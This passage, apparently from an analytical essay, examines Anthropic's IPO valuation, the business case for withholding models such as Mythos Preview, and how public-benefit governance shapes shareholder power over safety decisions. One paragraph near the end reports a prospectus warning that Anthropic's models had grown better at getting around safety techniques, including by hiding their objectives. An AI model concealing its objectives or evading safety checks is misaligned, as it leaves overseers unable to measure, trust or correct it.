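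*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower market value than the opening figure of $1.4 trillion would suggest, probably because the two estimates count different numbers of shares. The opening figure was "fully diluted", so it included shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. Counting those shares, the closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion.

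Peterson calculates that a valuation of $2 trillion would require Anthropic's revenue to reach $3.12 trillion in year ten in his reference case, or $820 billion in the easier one. Interpolating between his results gives about $2.0 trillion or $530 billion for a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's sales have grown a lot since May, but this makes little difference, because doubling the starting revenue lowers his reference figures by only 2% to 3%.

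Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*, wrote that companies in the AI chip supply chain were investing $26 billion. These companies also profit when Anthropic buys more compute, so their investment is weaker evidence that the shares are good value than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

### Two ways to read restraint

Some investors could see withholding a model as a sign of strength. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, Nolan wrote that its unusual stance "could pay off in the long run" because the company was ahead on capability and increasingly aligned with the businesses and security teams it wanted as customers. On this view, turning down sales shows that a company has something its competitors lack and that large customers can trust it with sensitive work.

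The argument is strongest when withholding a model means giving up a lot of revenue, because a company with an ordinary model would not give up that much just to look impressive. Anthropic's shortage of compute in April weakens the argument, since the company had less capacity to sell the model anyway.

Other observers pointed to lost sales and the risk of government intervention. After the US government's order in June, Roytburg asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the chance that officials would switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. David Linthicum, the cloud-computing analyst, told her that the conflict hurt Anthropic most, including its future share price. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions of dollars in the same way. A developer's public warnings about its own model help it win customers, but they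 also give officials a reason to act and so may bring more intervention.

The share price cannot settle the disagreement. In the earlier example, withholding Mythos Preview cost $2.4 billion, only 0.25% of the May valuation. A slight increase in customers' trust or in political risk could change the valuation by more than that. The Nasdaq fell by 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) noted that US indexes had hit seven-month lows. Market movements of that size would hide any effect of a single decision about a model.

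Analysts' recommendations do not show which of the two views is right either. The investment bank Needham rated the shares a "buy" with a target of $150, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). But investors who bought in November were buying shares in a company that restricts only some of its models' abilities, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how they would value one that kept its best models off the market for a year.

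### Safety and the duty to shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets it put some of its aims ahead of profit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

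This lets directors withhold a profitable model but doesn't require them to. They could reasonably argue either that a delay protects the public or that the revenue from a release would pay for safety research. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares less, particularly when a dispute like the one with the Pentagon draws attention to it.

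Anthropic shareholders who dislike a decision to withhold a model have little power to reverse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Investors can still sell their shares. If that lowered the price, raising money for compute would become more expensive for Anthropic, and the shares it uses to pay staff would be worth less.

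Anthropic also gave investors a financial reason to want caution when it warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported. Suppose an early release would bring in an extra $2.4 billion but add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an incident that destroys the company. At a market value of $1.3 trillion, the added risk is an expected loss of $2.6 billion to shareholders, so they would be slightly better off if Anthropic waited. At half the added risk, they could expect to gain $1.1 billion from the early release, though people outside the company might still be worse off.

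Anthropic told investors in the November 2 amendment that a delay had become more likely. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold above which its safety policy commits it to delay a model in some circumstances. It met that threshold eight days later. Showing that a model is safe enough to release may also become harder. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline.

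Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wants credit for its mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. A prospectus is meant to attract buyers, so its tone is weak evidence of what the founders would do. But investors who bought shares because the prospectus reassured them may object more loudly if Anthropic later gives up a lot of revenue.
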